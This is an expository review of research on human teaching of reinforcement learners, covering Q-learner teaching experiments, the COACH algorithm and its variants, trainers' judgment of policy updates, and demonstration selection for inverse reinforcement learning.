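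This supports the communication hypothesis beyond nine-tile gardens. But much of the evidence concerns what people expect a punishment to do, and they could be wrong about that. A preference for mild punishment can also have other causes. In *Costliness and Social Context Shape Punishment and Partner Rejection Decisions*, Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine a colleague who wasn't making an extra effort, such as a lawyer who never prepared cases in his free time. People were more willing to give him a demerit, or to drop him for another partner, if the consequences for him would be milder. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between the two responses. Someone who is leaving a partner has little reason to teach him, so at least part of the preference for mild punishment may be a dislike of disproportionate penalties.

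People also punish when doing so can't send a message. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) reports that players in an economic game paid to punish unfair partners who would never find out about it. They punished more often and more heavily when the partner would know, so communication was one of their motives but not the only one. In an experiment reported in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023), players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other, had a separate way to tell their partners how they felt. These messages reduced the punishment of partners who had betrayed them but did not come close to replacing it. Similarly, Sophie's trainers used the reward signal less for encouragement once they had a separate button for it.

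Observers can also learn something about the person who imposes a punishment. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured what people conclude from watching an authority punish someone, and built a model that reproduces their conclusions. Punishment sometimes teaches people that an act was wrong, and sometimes makes them see the authority as less legitimate. In the model, the same rational process can lead observers to either conclusion. The action-signalling dog cannot conclude that its trainer is less legitimate, because it assumes that the trainer is punishing it in order to teach.

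## Teaching Q-learners: do people assume a short-sighted pupil?

The trainers in the virtual-dog experiments may have been giving rewards after all, but to a pupil they assumed was short-sighted. Chuang and colleagues looked into this by asking people to teach several kinds of Q-learner, reasoning that people would do best with the pupil closest to the one they had in mind. They also computed how quickly a very good teacher could do the same job with rewards alone.

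### A dog that starts next to the door

The garden is a row of four tiles, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, with a door to the right of tile 4. The dog starts on tile 4. If it goes through the door, it reappears on tile 4, and if it tries to step left from tile 1, it stays where it is. The trainer wants the dog to prefer going right on every tile.

If she praises the dog for going home, it will keep going home from tile 4 and seldom visit the other three tiles, so she can't teach it anything there. To teach it about those tiles, she first has to drive it away by punishing it for going home or praising it for leaving, and then reverse those lessons. Chuang and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to forage. A girl standing next to a bush full of berries has to leave the bush before she can learn how to find one.

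After each step, the trainer set a slider between −1 and 1 or pressed a "do nothing" button, which counted as 0. A "brain scanner" above the garden showed how much the dog liked each direction on each tile and which way it planned to go. On one step in ten, the dog ignored its plan and chose a direction at random, and a squirrel appeared on that side to explain the move. Training ended when the dog planned to go right on all four tiles, or after 40 steps. Each person trained three dogs.

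### The teacher's decision problem

The Q-learning dogs updated their estimates as Fido did in his corridor, except that the reward, r, came only from the trainer. After each step, a dog changed only its estimate for the action it had just taken, moving it a fraction α of the way towards r plus γ times the highest estimate on the next tile.

Choosing r is itself a Markov decision process, with the teacher as the agent. Its state includes the tile the dog was on, the action it took and the tile it reached. It also includes the dog's whole table of estimates, because the same reward can affect two dogs differently if their tables differ. The teacher's action is the value of r she sends. The dog then updates its table and moves again, producing her next state. She receives a penalty of 1 for every step until the dog has learned the target policy, so an optimal teacher minimizes the expected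 number of steps.

Chuang and colleagues proved that this number does not depend on the dog's learning rate, α, or discount factor, γ. Apart from random moves, a dog's choice depends only on how it ranks the actions on its tile, and the teacher can always find a reward that gives the latest action the rank she wants. Suppose a dog has just stepped left, its estimates for both directions were 0, and its best estimate on the tile it reached is 0.5. The teacher wants it to prefer right. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate for left will be 0.1 × (r + 0.45), so she needs a reward r below −0.45. For a second dog with a γ of 0, any negative reward is enough. She sends the two dogs different rewards, but their rankings stay identical, so she finishes teaching both at the same time. To do this, she must know α and γ, see the dogs' estimates and be free to send a reward of any size.

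To find the number of steps, the researchers trained a neural network to play the teacher and ran the best version 1,000 times. It took 11 steps on average.

*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain what those steps are used for. A teacher who can place a Q-learner in any state, but can't choose its actions, can teach it the right action there in an average of at most one visit fewer than the number of actions. With two directions, that means one visit per tile, or four steps for the whole garden. A teacher who controls only the rewards must also steer the dog to each tile. In the worst case, the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with the distance to the least accessible state. If a learner slips on one step in ten and every slip leads to a dead end, it completes a 20-step passage only about one time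 in eight. Demonstrations largely avoid the problem, because a teacher who performs the task passes through the important states herself.

Eleven steps is a good score, but a simple strategy apparently does better under the rules as Chuang and colleagues describe them. Whenever the dog steps left, the teacher punishes it just enough to make it prefer right on that tile. Whenever it steps right from tile 2, 3 or 4, she punishes it just enough to make it prefer left there. Once it reaches tile 1, she needs only one more step, because she can make it prefer right whichever way it goes.

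Without squirrels, the dog takes 1.5 steps on average to get from tile 4 to tile 3. It then takes another 2.5 to reach tile 2 and another 3.5 to reach tile 1, because a dog that turns back runs all the way home and has to start again. The last step brings the total to 8.5. Squirrels raise it to about 8.7.

### One algorithm, two descriptions

Two of the dogs in the experiment were action-signalling learners. The first updated its beliefs in much the same way as the action-signalling learners that Ho and colleagues used. When it received a signal r, it multiplied the probability that its latest action was correct by e^(κr), where κ is a constant, and then rescaled the probabilities for that tile to add up to 1.

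Rescaling doesn't change which direction ranks first. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal adds κr to the action's score. The constant κ stretches all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their order either. A dog that starts undecided therefore prefers the action with the highest total feedback.

The second dog uses the average instead of the total. When an action receives its nth signal, r, the average becomes

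(1 − 1/n) × old average + (1/n) × r

This is the Q-learning update with γ = 0 and α = 1/n. The dog behaves the same whether we describe it as working out what its trainer wants or as chasing the next treat, so a trainer's success with it doesn't show which description she had in mind. This equivalence also suggests another explanation for the earlier dog experiments, in which people could teach action-signalling learners but not far-sighted reward-maximising ones. The difference may have come from how far the dogs looked ahead.

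The equivalence is limited because switching from totals to averages changes the algorithm. For example, an action with five praises and three punishments has a higher total than an action with one praise, but a lower average. The equivalence also requires the dog to treat every tile separately. One of Ho and colleagues' learners considered only certain policies, so a signal on one tile could change its beliefs about another. A short-sighted Q-learner with a separate estimate for every tile can't make that inference.

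### Which dogs could people teach?

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 749 in the analysis. All participants could see the brain scanner. For about half of them, it changed as they moved the slider, so they could see a signal's effect before sending it. For the others, it changed only after they sent the signal. The four Q-learners all had a learning rate of 0.9.

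| Learner | Dogs trained, with preview | Dogs trained, without | Steps when successful, with preview | Steps when successful, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action-signalling, total | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
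| Action-signalling, average | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

People were about twice as successful at training the most short-sighted Q-learner as the most far-sighted one, though the results for γ = 0 and γ = 0.1 are too close to tell apart. Far-sighted dogs can respond to feedback in confusing ways. Suppose a trainer has praised a dog with γ = 0.9 for going left on tile 3, raising its estimate of that action's value from 0 to 0.9. When the dog first steps left from tile 4, the trainer sends −0.5. The dog's estimate for that step becomes 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.28, so it rises from 0 despite the punishment. With γ = 0, it would have fallen to −0.45.

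Chuang and colleagues also conclude that people prefer a pupil with a high learning rate. The evidence is weaker here, because it comes from comparing the γ = 0 Q-learner to the averaging dog. That dog's learning rate starts at 1, higher than the Q-learner's 0.9, and falls with each signal about the same action. Nobody tested a short-sighted dog with a constant low rate.

The comparison does show that a dog with a long memory is hard to teach when the trainer has to reverse her lessons. If she praises the dog with +1 three times for going left from tile 4 and then wants to undo this, a single −1 takes the short-sighted Q-learner's estimate from almost 1 to about −0.8. The averaging dog needs three punishments to get back to 0 and a fourth to go below it. If feedback is a message about the correct action, praise for leaving home is also a false message, and an action-signalling dog keeps counting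 it as evidence. The task is therefore unfavourable to these learners in a way that the earlier garden path was not, so their poor results here are only weak evidence against the idea that people mean their feedback as communication.

Trainers changed their feedback as the lesson went on. For each trainer, the researchers simulated 1,000 Q-learning dogs and trained them on that trainer's feedback, shuffling its order for each action on each tile. None of these dogs learned the target policy.

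The preview had no significant effect on the success rate (p = 0.42), but successful trainers who had it needed slightly fewer steps (p < 0.05). Both groups could see the dog's preferences and plans, so the experiment didn't test how people would teach without a scanner.

### The missing fast learners

Even the people with the easiest dogs failed about half the time, and successful trainers took roughly twice the network's 11 steps. But the comparison is less fair than it looks, because Chuang and colleagues left out the 203 of 2,247 dogs (9%) that learned in fewer than 11 steps. In their example, someone punishes every step while the dog happens to go left each time, and the dog learns the whole policy in four steps. They attribute this to luck and probably a misunderstanding of the goal.

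Some of these trainers may well have misunderstood, but punishing a step to the left is a good way to teach a dog to go right, and the 8.5-step strategy consists almost entirely of punishment. The network's average of 11 also includes its lucky runs, while the exclusion made it impossible for people to average less than 11. The 40-step limit has the opposite effect, because the slowest dogs count as failures and don't raise the average number of steps.

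By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 35% of the dogs left after the exclusion learned the policy across all conditions, in about 22 steps on average. Counting the 203 excluded fast dogs as successes raises the success rate to about 41% and lowers the average to between 18 and 20 steps. People still do much worse than the network, but the gap is smaller.

### Telling the two accounts apart

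Chuang and colleagues suggest that people assume their pupil is predictable and responds mainly to the latest signal. The results fit this, but such a pupil might be easier to teach whatever people assume about it. The proof that all Q-learners are equally teachable applies to a perfect teacher with unlimited rewards. Real trainers make mistakes, and the slider in this study stopped at 1. Mistakes are easier to undo when one signal can correct the dog. The instructions may also have encouraged people to see the dog as short-sighted, since they explained that it does whatever it likes most on each tile.

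A more direct test would be to ask trainers to predict what a dog will do after a given series of signals. Trainers who expect it to stop going home once the treats end probably see it as working for rewards, while those who expect it to continue seem to think it has learned what they want. Researchers could also observe whether a trainer who has taught part of a path teaches the remaining tiles one by one or expects the dog to work them out. A pupil that only compares immediate rewards can't work them out, but one that reasons about the trainer's goal might.

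We can't tell from the persistence of positive reward cycles whether trainers believe they are rewarding a short-sighted dog or sending it messages. A trainer with the first belief would have no more reason to suspect that her praise was causing the cycles than a trainer with the second.

Sarin and colleagues' finding that people expect harmless punishments to work is more informative, because a pupil that cares only about immediate reward has no reason to respond to them. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at a person with punishments directed at an action, including cases where the recipient mistook one kind for the other. People predicted the recipient's future behaviour based on which kind the recipient believed the punishment to be, even when that belief was wrong. This supports the view that people use punishment to communicate rather than to reward or penalise a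 short-sighted pupil, at least when the pupil is human, though they may well expect less understanding from a dog.

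## COACH: feedback that depends on how the learner is doing

TAMER, SABL and Policy Shaping all assume that trainers give the same action the same signal throughout training. Trainers in several earlier studies praised less as their learners improved, but this is weak evidence against the assumption, because tired trainers would also praise less. To rule out tiredness, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people would reward or punish the same step depending on what the learner had done before.

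### One step, judged by three groups

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They read in the instructions that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and they saw an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left, and good dogs took the shortest route around them.

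Each worker watched the dog make three trips and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. The dog followed a script. On the first two trips, one group saw bad behaviour, another saw alright behaviour and a third saw good behaviour. On the last trip every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step:

| First two trips | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
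|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05, one-sided |

Ratings differed significantly across the three groups (p < 0.01). The group that had watched a bad dog gave higher ratings than either of the others (p < 0.01 for both, corrected for multiple comparisons), and the other two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

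So people's ratings depend on what the dog did before, but the evidence that they reward the detour after seeing a bad dog is weaker. The test statistic for that group was 1.71, which is significant only because the researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The gap between the mean and the median also suggests that a fair number of people in this group punished the step.

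The paper doesn't report how many people took part. The test statistic for the alright group, 3.15, is impossible with fewer than 13 people, and a rough calculation from the means and standard deviations suggests 15 to 20 in each group.

### Did people judge the policy or just feel surprised?

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback depends on the learner's current policy. But the workers had read labels and seen examples before training began, and behaviour usually looks better after something worse. They may have been comparing the step with what they had been led to expect, without forming any view of how the dog chooses its actions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the dog's past behaviour was the source of both the expectation and the evidence about its policy. A study that described a dog as bad and then showed it behaving well could separate them.

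Neither explanation accounts for the alright group. Those people expected a detour and saw one, so a rating based purely on comparison should have been near 0, but they gave the lowest average rating of the three groups. Perhaps people always consider a detour a mistake, and are more lenient only when the dog used to do worse. Or they may have been annoyed to see the same mistake a third time, particularly if they had punished it on the first two trips. In either case, feedback would depend partly on the action itself and partly on how it compares with the dog's earlier behavior.

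The step may also have meant different things to the three groups. If the dog used to run through the green tiles, stepping left at least avoids them, and its trainer doesn't yet know what it will do next, whereas a trainer who has watched the detour twice does.

*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* gives some support for the broader conclusion. In this study, people taught social norms to a simulated robot and could either tell it how to act or evaluate what it had done. Their choice depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The learner's progress therefore seems to affect the kind of teaching people use as well as the ratings they give.

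### Why the advantage is a good model

The advantage, introduced with Fido's corridor, is an action's value minus the average value of the learner's own choices. Suppose a learner has three actions, worth 10, 6 and 2, and already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay fixed. If it nearly always picks the worst action, its average is about 2, and the middle action has an advantage of about 6 − 2 = +4. If it nearly always picks the best, its average is about 10, and the middle action has an advantage of about 6 − 10 = −4.

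| Learner's usual action | Feedback for the worst action | For the middle action | For the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Middle | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Best | −8 | −4 | 0 |

MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage to explain three training strategies from behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that studies how to change behaviour. All three appear in the table.

The last column shows *diminishing returns*. The trainer praises the best action less and less as the learner adopts it, and stops once it has become a habit. This saves effort, and she doesn't have to announce when training is over. If the learner slips, she can start praising the action again.

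In the first row, the best action gets twice as much praise as the middle one because it is twice as large an improvement. This is called *differential feedback*, and it lets the learner make the most important changes first.

The middle column shows *policy shaping* (unrelated to the algorithm of the same name), in which the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better. A learner that has never tried the best action can still get useful feedback this way, since there is nearly always some small improvement to reward. Otherwise, the trainer might have to wait a long time for the learner to find the right behaviour by chance.

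The experiment with the three dogs tested only policy shaping. The advantage correctly predicts a positive rating after a bad dog and a negative one after a good dog, but it predicts 0 for the alright group, where people gave −18.3. It describes these ratings better than a fixed verdict, which can't explain why they changed, but it is only an approximation.

### Letting the trainer replace the critic

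Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH, is the learner that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model. It is a variant of the *actor-critic* algorithms, which have two parts. The actor is the policy, a set of adjustable numbers, θ, that fix the probability of each action. The critic estimates the value of each state, and after each step it calculates how much better or worse things went than expected:

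δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

For the Fido who tosses a coin on every tile, stepping right from B gives a δ of about +0.14, the same as the advantage calculated earlier. If the outcome of a step is partly random, δ varies each time Fido takes it, but its average is still the advantage.

If people's feedback already measures the advantage, the algorithm doesn't need a critic, because the trainer does the critic's job. COACH puts her signal, f, where δ would have gone:

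change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability of the action the learner took, and its gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and a signal of 0 leaves θ unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the learner tries each action. If Fido goes left only one time in ten, his trainer can comment on it only that often, so each comment has to count for more.

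Suppose Fido has a number θ for each of the two directions on B, and goes right with probability e^θ_right / (e^θ_left + e^θ_right). The two numbers start equal, and α is 1. A +1 for going right raises the probability of right from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second +1 raises it to 0.82. The feedback only makes him more or less likely to repeat what he just did. He doesn't store a prediction of what his trainer will send or a belief about what she wants.

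This improves the policy because of a standard result on *policy gradients*. If the learner visits states and chooses actions according to its own policy, and the signal equals the action value Q(s, a) on average, the updates follow the gradient of total discounted reward upward. The average update stays the same if we subtract from Q any amount that is the same for every action in that state. This is because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and a constant added to every signal cancels out on average. V(s) is such an amount, and subtracting it from Q gives the advantage. COACH therefore converges to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, as long as the feedback is right on average.

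### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simple version of TAMER in a grid of 40 squares. The learner had to get from one corner to another without taking the direct route, which ran through forbidden squares. A program acted as the trainer and used three kinds of feedback. The first rewarded the learner only for reaching the goal and penalized it only for entering forbidden squares. The second added +1 for each correct action. The third used the exact advantage of each action under the learner's current policy.

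| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and penalties only | Learns well | Can fail | Poor, but reasonable when feedback also reaches earlier actions |
| +1 for each correct action | Poor | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Exact advantage | Poor for most of training | Very poor at first, later often good | Best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH was the most versatile of the three. When Q-learning was given praise for correct actions, it failed because it found cycles of positive reward and avoided the goal. With the advantage as feedback, Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29%.

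The test was easier for COACH than training by a person would be, since no human trainer can calculate the learner's exact advantage. The version of TAMER was also unusual because, according to the paper's formula, it added every signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's original moves its prediction towards the latest signal. Early feedback stays in a running total at full weight, which seems a particular handicap when feedback is supposed to change.

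### Five behaviours for a robot

Feedback to a real robot is late and sparse. The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose one of five actions: forward, backward, turn left, turn right or stay still. Human responses usually arrive 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. Real-time COACH accounts for this delay by assigning each signal to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier.

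It also spreads each signal over earlier actions with an *eligibility trace*, e, a fading record of what the robot has been doing. On every step the algorithm computes

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

and then changes θ by α × f × e. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. With λ = 0.95, an action from one second earlier still gets about a fifth of the credit of the latest one. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier gets more than four-fifths. The robot kept both records. The trainer's +1 and −1 buttons used the short one, and a +4 button used the long one, so she could comment on the last moment or reward a whole performance.

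The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, taught the robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer taught three of them simply by responding to what the robot did. One was to follow the ball, another was to approach it when it was far away and back off when it was near, and the third was to back away when it was near and turn away when it was far.

The other two required the trainer to combine lessons. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, and separately taught it the same for the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went from one to the other. To teach it to find the cylinder, the trainer used *lure training*, a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it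 to the cylinder and rewarded everything it had done on the way with a single +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder by itself.

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer took to check the result. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it had no way to reward a long sequence of actions at once.

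This shows that COACH can work on a physical robot, but it isn't a fair comparison. The only trainer had helped to design COACH and taught with the strategies it was built for. The paper gives no success rates over repeated attempts. The failure with the lure also concerns the long eligibility trace, not the interpretation of feedback as advantage. A learner that treats feedback as reward could also use such a trace, and Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm from which one can build a TAMER agent, already does.

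### How faint praise can undo a lesson

TAMER's forgetting has more to do with how it treats feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a case where it happens every time. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large signal. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for this, and it moved forward instead.

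TAMER learns to predict the size of the signal, so a small reward after large ones lowers its prediction. Suppose the robot predicts 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward, and its learning rate is 0.5. A reward of 1 for staying is 4 less than predicted, so the prediction falls from 5 to 3. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot does that instead, even though its trainer has just rewarded it for staying. This can't happen in COACH, because any positive signal makes the latest action more likely.

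A trainer whose praise gradually fades runs the same risk with TAMER. She means a small "good" to acknowledge something the robot already does well, but the algorithm treats it as a lower rating. Stopping altogether does no harm in Knox and Stone's version, which ignores silence, so silence is safer for this learner than mild approval, though few trainers would expect that.

Q-learning has a similar difficulty because it assumes that rewards follow a fixed rule. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma makes the general point that the classical guarantees that rewards can be added safely apply to fixed signals, but human feedback changes during training.

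### How far ahead does COACH look?

Shah and colleagues later found that COACH omits a factor from the theory behind it. The policy-gradient result multiplies an update made t steps into an attempt by γᵗ, because later steps contribute less to the discounted total. Without this factor, COACH gives the tenth step as much weight as the first, as if γ were 1.

Their example has five states. From the middle one, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. COACH goes left whatever γ is.

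The paper considers three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, the advantage, and a signal that is 1 when the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise. Its abstract and conclusion both state that COACH can end up with a suboptimal policy under all three, but according to its detailed argument, COACH should converge when the feedback is the advantage. The claim about the matching signal also seems doubtful for tasks that never end. A learner that always matches the target policy gets the highest possible signal on every step, so no discount factor would make another policy better.

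Shah and colleagues propose a variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, which restores the missing factor and removes λ, so that the record of past actions doesn't fade within an attempt:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

change in θ = α × γᵗ × f × e

They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. With immediate reward, they show that E-COACH's updates are on average the same as those of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and that it converges to a local optimum or a *saddle point*, a flat spot that is not a peak. The proof for feedback that matches the target policy relies on the endless sum of signals described earlier, so it has the same exception for tasks that end at a goal.

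Because E-COACH is equivalent to REINFORCE, which maximises reward, it will try to maximise whatever its trainer sends and can be drawn into a positive reward cycle. If Fido's trainer always sends +1 for a step to the right and −0.5 for a step to the left, the praise for stepping right also reinforces the step left that made it possible. The original COACH avoids this when λ is 0, because each signal then affects only the latest action. With a long enough memory, a learner designed to treat feedback as commentary can end up maximising it as reward. λ was 0 in the grid test where COACH did well with praise for correct actions and Q-learning failed.

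When the feedback equals the advantage, a long memory of past actions does not bias learning. Whatever a learner's usual behavior, the advantages of its actions average zero because they are measured against its own average. If a dog habitually paces, the feedback for pacing therefore averages zero. The proof for E-COACH uses the same fact, which means that signals for later actions add noise but no bias to the credit for an earlier one.

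Human trainers may not adjust their feedback this thoroughly. In the virtual-dog experiments by Ho and colleagues, trainers reduced their praise for the first steps of the path no faster for dogs that walked back and forth to collect it than for the other dogs. A trainer who reported the exact advantage would have stopped rewarding the walking back and forth.

The missing discount factor itself probably matters less in practice. Few people have a precise γ in mind when they train a robot, and E-COACH's correction has the drawback of giving later feedback less weight. With γ = 0.9, feedback on the twentieth step after the start counts only about an eighth as much as feedback on the first.

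### Deep COACH

For the TurtleBot study, MacGlashan and colleagues designed the image features that the robot learned from by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced these features with a neural network that learns from raw pixels. They tested the result, Deep COACH, in the video game Minecraft, where an agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a room or keep walking clockwise around the edge.

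A neural network would normally need far more feedback signals than a person is willing to give, so the researchers made three changes. Before any human feedback, they trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images of the room, then kept that part fixed. The agent also stored each signal with up to ten of the steps that led to it, and reused these recordings many times. Finally, the researchers added a term that kept the probabilities of the three actions close together, so that a few signals were enough to change which action was most likely. They reasoned that a trainer who sees no response to her feedback will get frustrated and give up.

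Two of the paper's authors trained the agents with fewer than 100 signals per run, in 10 to 15 minutes. Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, learned to reach the block reliably. On the walk around the room, Deep COACH circled steadily while Deep TAMER kept stopping. Deep COACH sometimes forgot what it had learned and cut across the middle, but it usually recovered. In some runs, Deep TAMER did not recover. The original COACH failed at both tasks and sometimes got stuck repeating a single action that feedback could not change.

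Feedback to Deep COACH declined as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. Since the trainers were testing a theory that predicts this decline, their behaviour is weak evidence of how other people would give feedback. The sample was also small, with only five runs of one task and three of the other.

Reusing old feedback fits poorly with COACH's premise that feedback depends on how the learner is doing. In the example with three actions, a trainer praises the middle one while the learner usually picks the worst. Once the learner usually picks the best, that praise is out of date, but the recording still contains it. Deep COACH corrects for changes in the probability of an action. If the agent chose an action with probability 0.2 at the time and would now choose it with probability 0.6, the old signal counts three times as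 much. This correction changes the signal's weight but can't turn a "good" into a "bad". The researchers also set no limit on how long the agent kept its recordings.

*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes the same problem in D-COACH, an unrelated algorithm despite its name. D-COACH's trainer corrects the robot's action by giving a direction, such as further left. As the robot learns, its action changes, and an old correction may push the new action too far, so D-COACH learns only from recent feedback. A later version, BD-COACH, learns to predict how the trainer would correct any given action, so it can estimate how she would correct what the robot does now.

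### Can trainers tell how the learner is doing?

A trainer could send the exact advantage only if she could read the learner's policy. In practice, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, she has to estimate the advantage from what she sees.

COACH can tolerate some errors in this estimate. Suppose the learner usually picks the middle action, worth 6, but its trainer thinks it still picks the worst. She will send 0, +4 and +8 for the worst, middle and best actions, when the correct signals are −4, 0 and +4. Every signal is too high by 4, and an error that is the same for every action cancels out on average. The error also cancels out if she bases her expectations on a label such as "bad dog" instead of the dog's policy, so the algorithm can still work if the rival explanation of the experiment is correct.

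But the error cancels only after many signals, and only if the learner tries all the actions. Until then, the learner gets +4 for a mediocre habit that should get 0. If it rarely tries anything else, the habit may become fixed before the error cancels. Deep COACH is especially prone to this because it always takes the action with the highest probability and learns from fewer than 100 signals. Errors that differ between actions don't cancel at all. For example, a trainer might misjudge what the learner will do after one action but not after another.

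People can follow a learner's progress closely on a small map, as the trainers of Ho and colleagues' scripted dog did. But that dog improved steadily and always walked the same ground, and a learner that is experimenting is harder to read. *Grounding Insight* (2026) re-examined 816 statements by people who had watched reinforcement learners. Observers often mistook exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn, and generally judged learning by success at the task. A trainer who makes this mistake will underrate a learner that is trying something new.

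Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can tell that their own feedback has helped. 280 people watched an agent collect coloured balls in a grid while avoiding lava, and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. The system then offered a new policy, the one from a ready-made set that best matched their corrections. Each person did this five times. Three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side before deciding which to keep, and knew that an update could make the agent worse.

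One group compared the two policies on the same board where they had given their feedback. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, they recognised it only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. Another group compared the policies on a board chosen to show how they differed, and recognised 72.7% of the harmful updates.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. That may be part of it, but the first group also had misleading evidence. An update can improve the agent on the board where someone corrected it but harm it on other boards, which this group never saw. When an update did help, the first group judged its effect on the original board correctly 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for the second group. The first group seems to have judged what it saw fairly well but generalised too far from it.

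The participants' task was also easier than a COACH trainer's. They compared two finished policies side by side, whereas a trainer has to compare each action with her memory of a policy that changes while she watches. If people often can't tell whether a learner has got better or worse, their feedback is unlikely to match the advantage of its actions, except in tasks simple enough to see all at once.

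Telling people where they misunderstand how a robot learns can help them teach it. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game. For some of them, a language model analysed what they said they were trying to teach, and the system used this to tell them where their idea of the robot differed from how it learned. These participants taught better than those who received information about the robot's performance or no feedback, which suggests that the robot's score alone is a poor guide to how it learns.

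The learner could also try to allow for its teacher's mistakes. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes a robot that estimates what its teacher believes about it, and describes a planned test in which people teach the robot the rule of a card game. One proposed measure is how often the teacher wrongly thinks the robot has understood. A robot that could detect this mistake would not treat its teacher's silence as evidence that it had learned the rule.

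## Choosing demonstrations: how far people fall short of an optimal teacher

A teacher who can do a task herself can demonstrate it instead of rating the learner's attempts. She then doesn't have to track the learner's progress or turn her judgment into a number, but she does have to choose what to demonstrate. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, tested how well people choose. They had people pick from a set of correct demonstrations and compared their choices with those of an algorithm designed to pick the most informative ones.

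### What a demonstration rules out

The learner in this study uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. It assumes that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

The features describe the state, for example its terrain, and the weights represent how much the teacher likes or dislikes each one. The learner has to work out the weights. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted total of each feature that follows if the teacher takes action a in state s and then continues with her usual policy. The value of the action is then w · μ(s, a), the same totals multiplied by their weights and added up. If the teacher takes action a, the learner concludes that no other action b would have been better:

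w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every action b

Each inequality rules out all the weightings under which b would have been the better choice.

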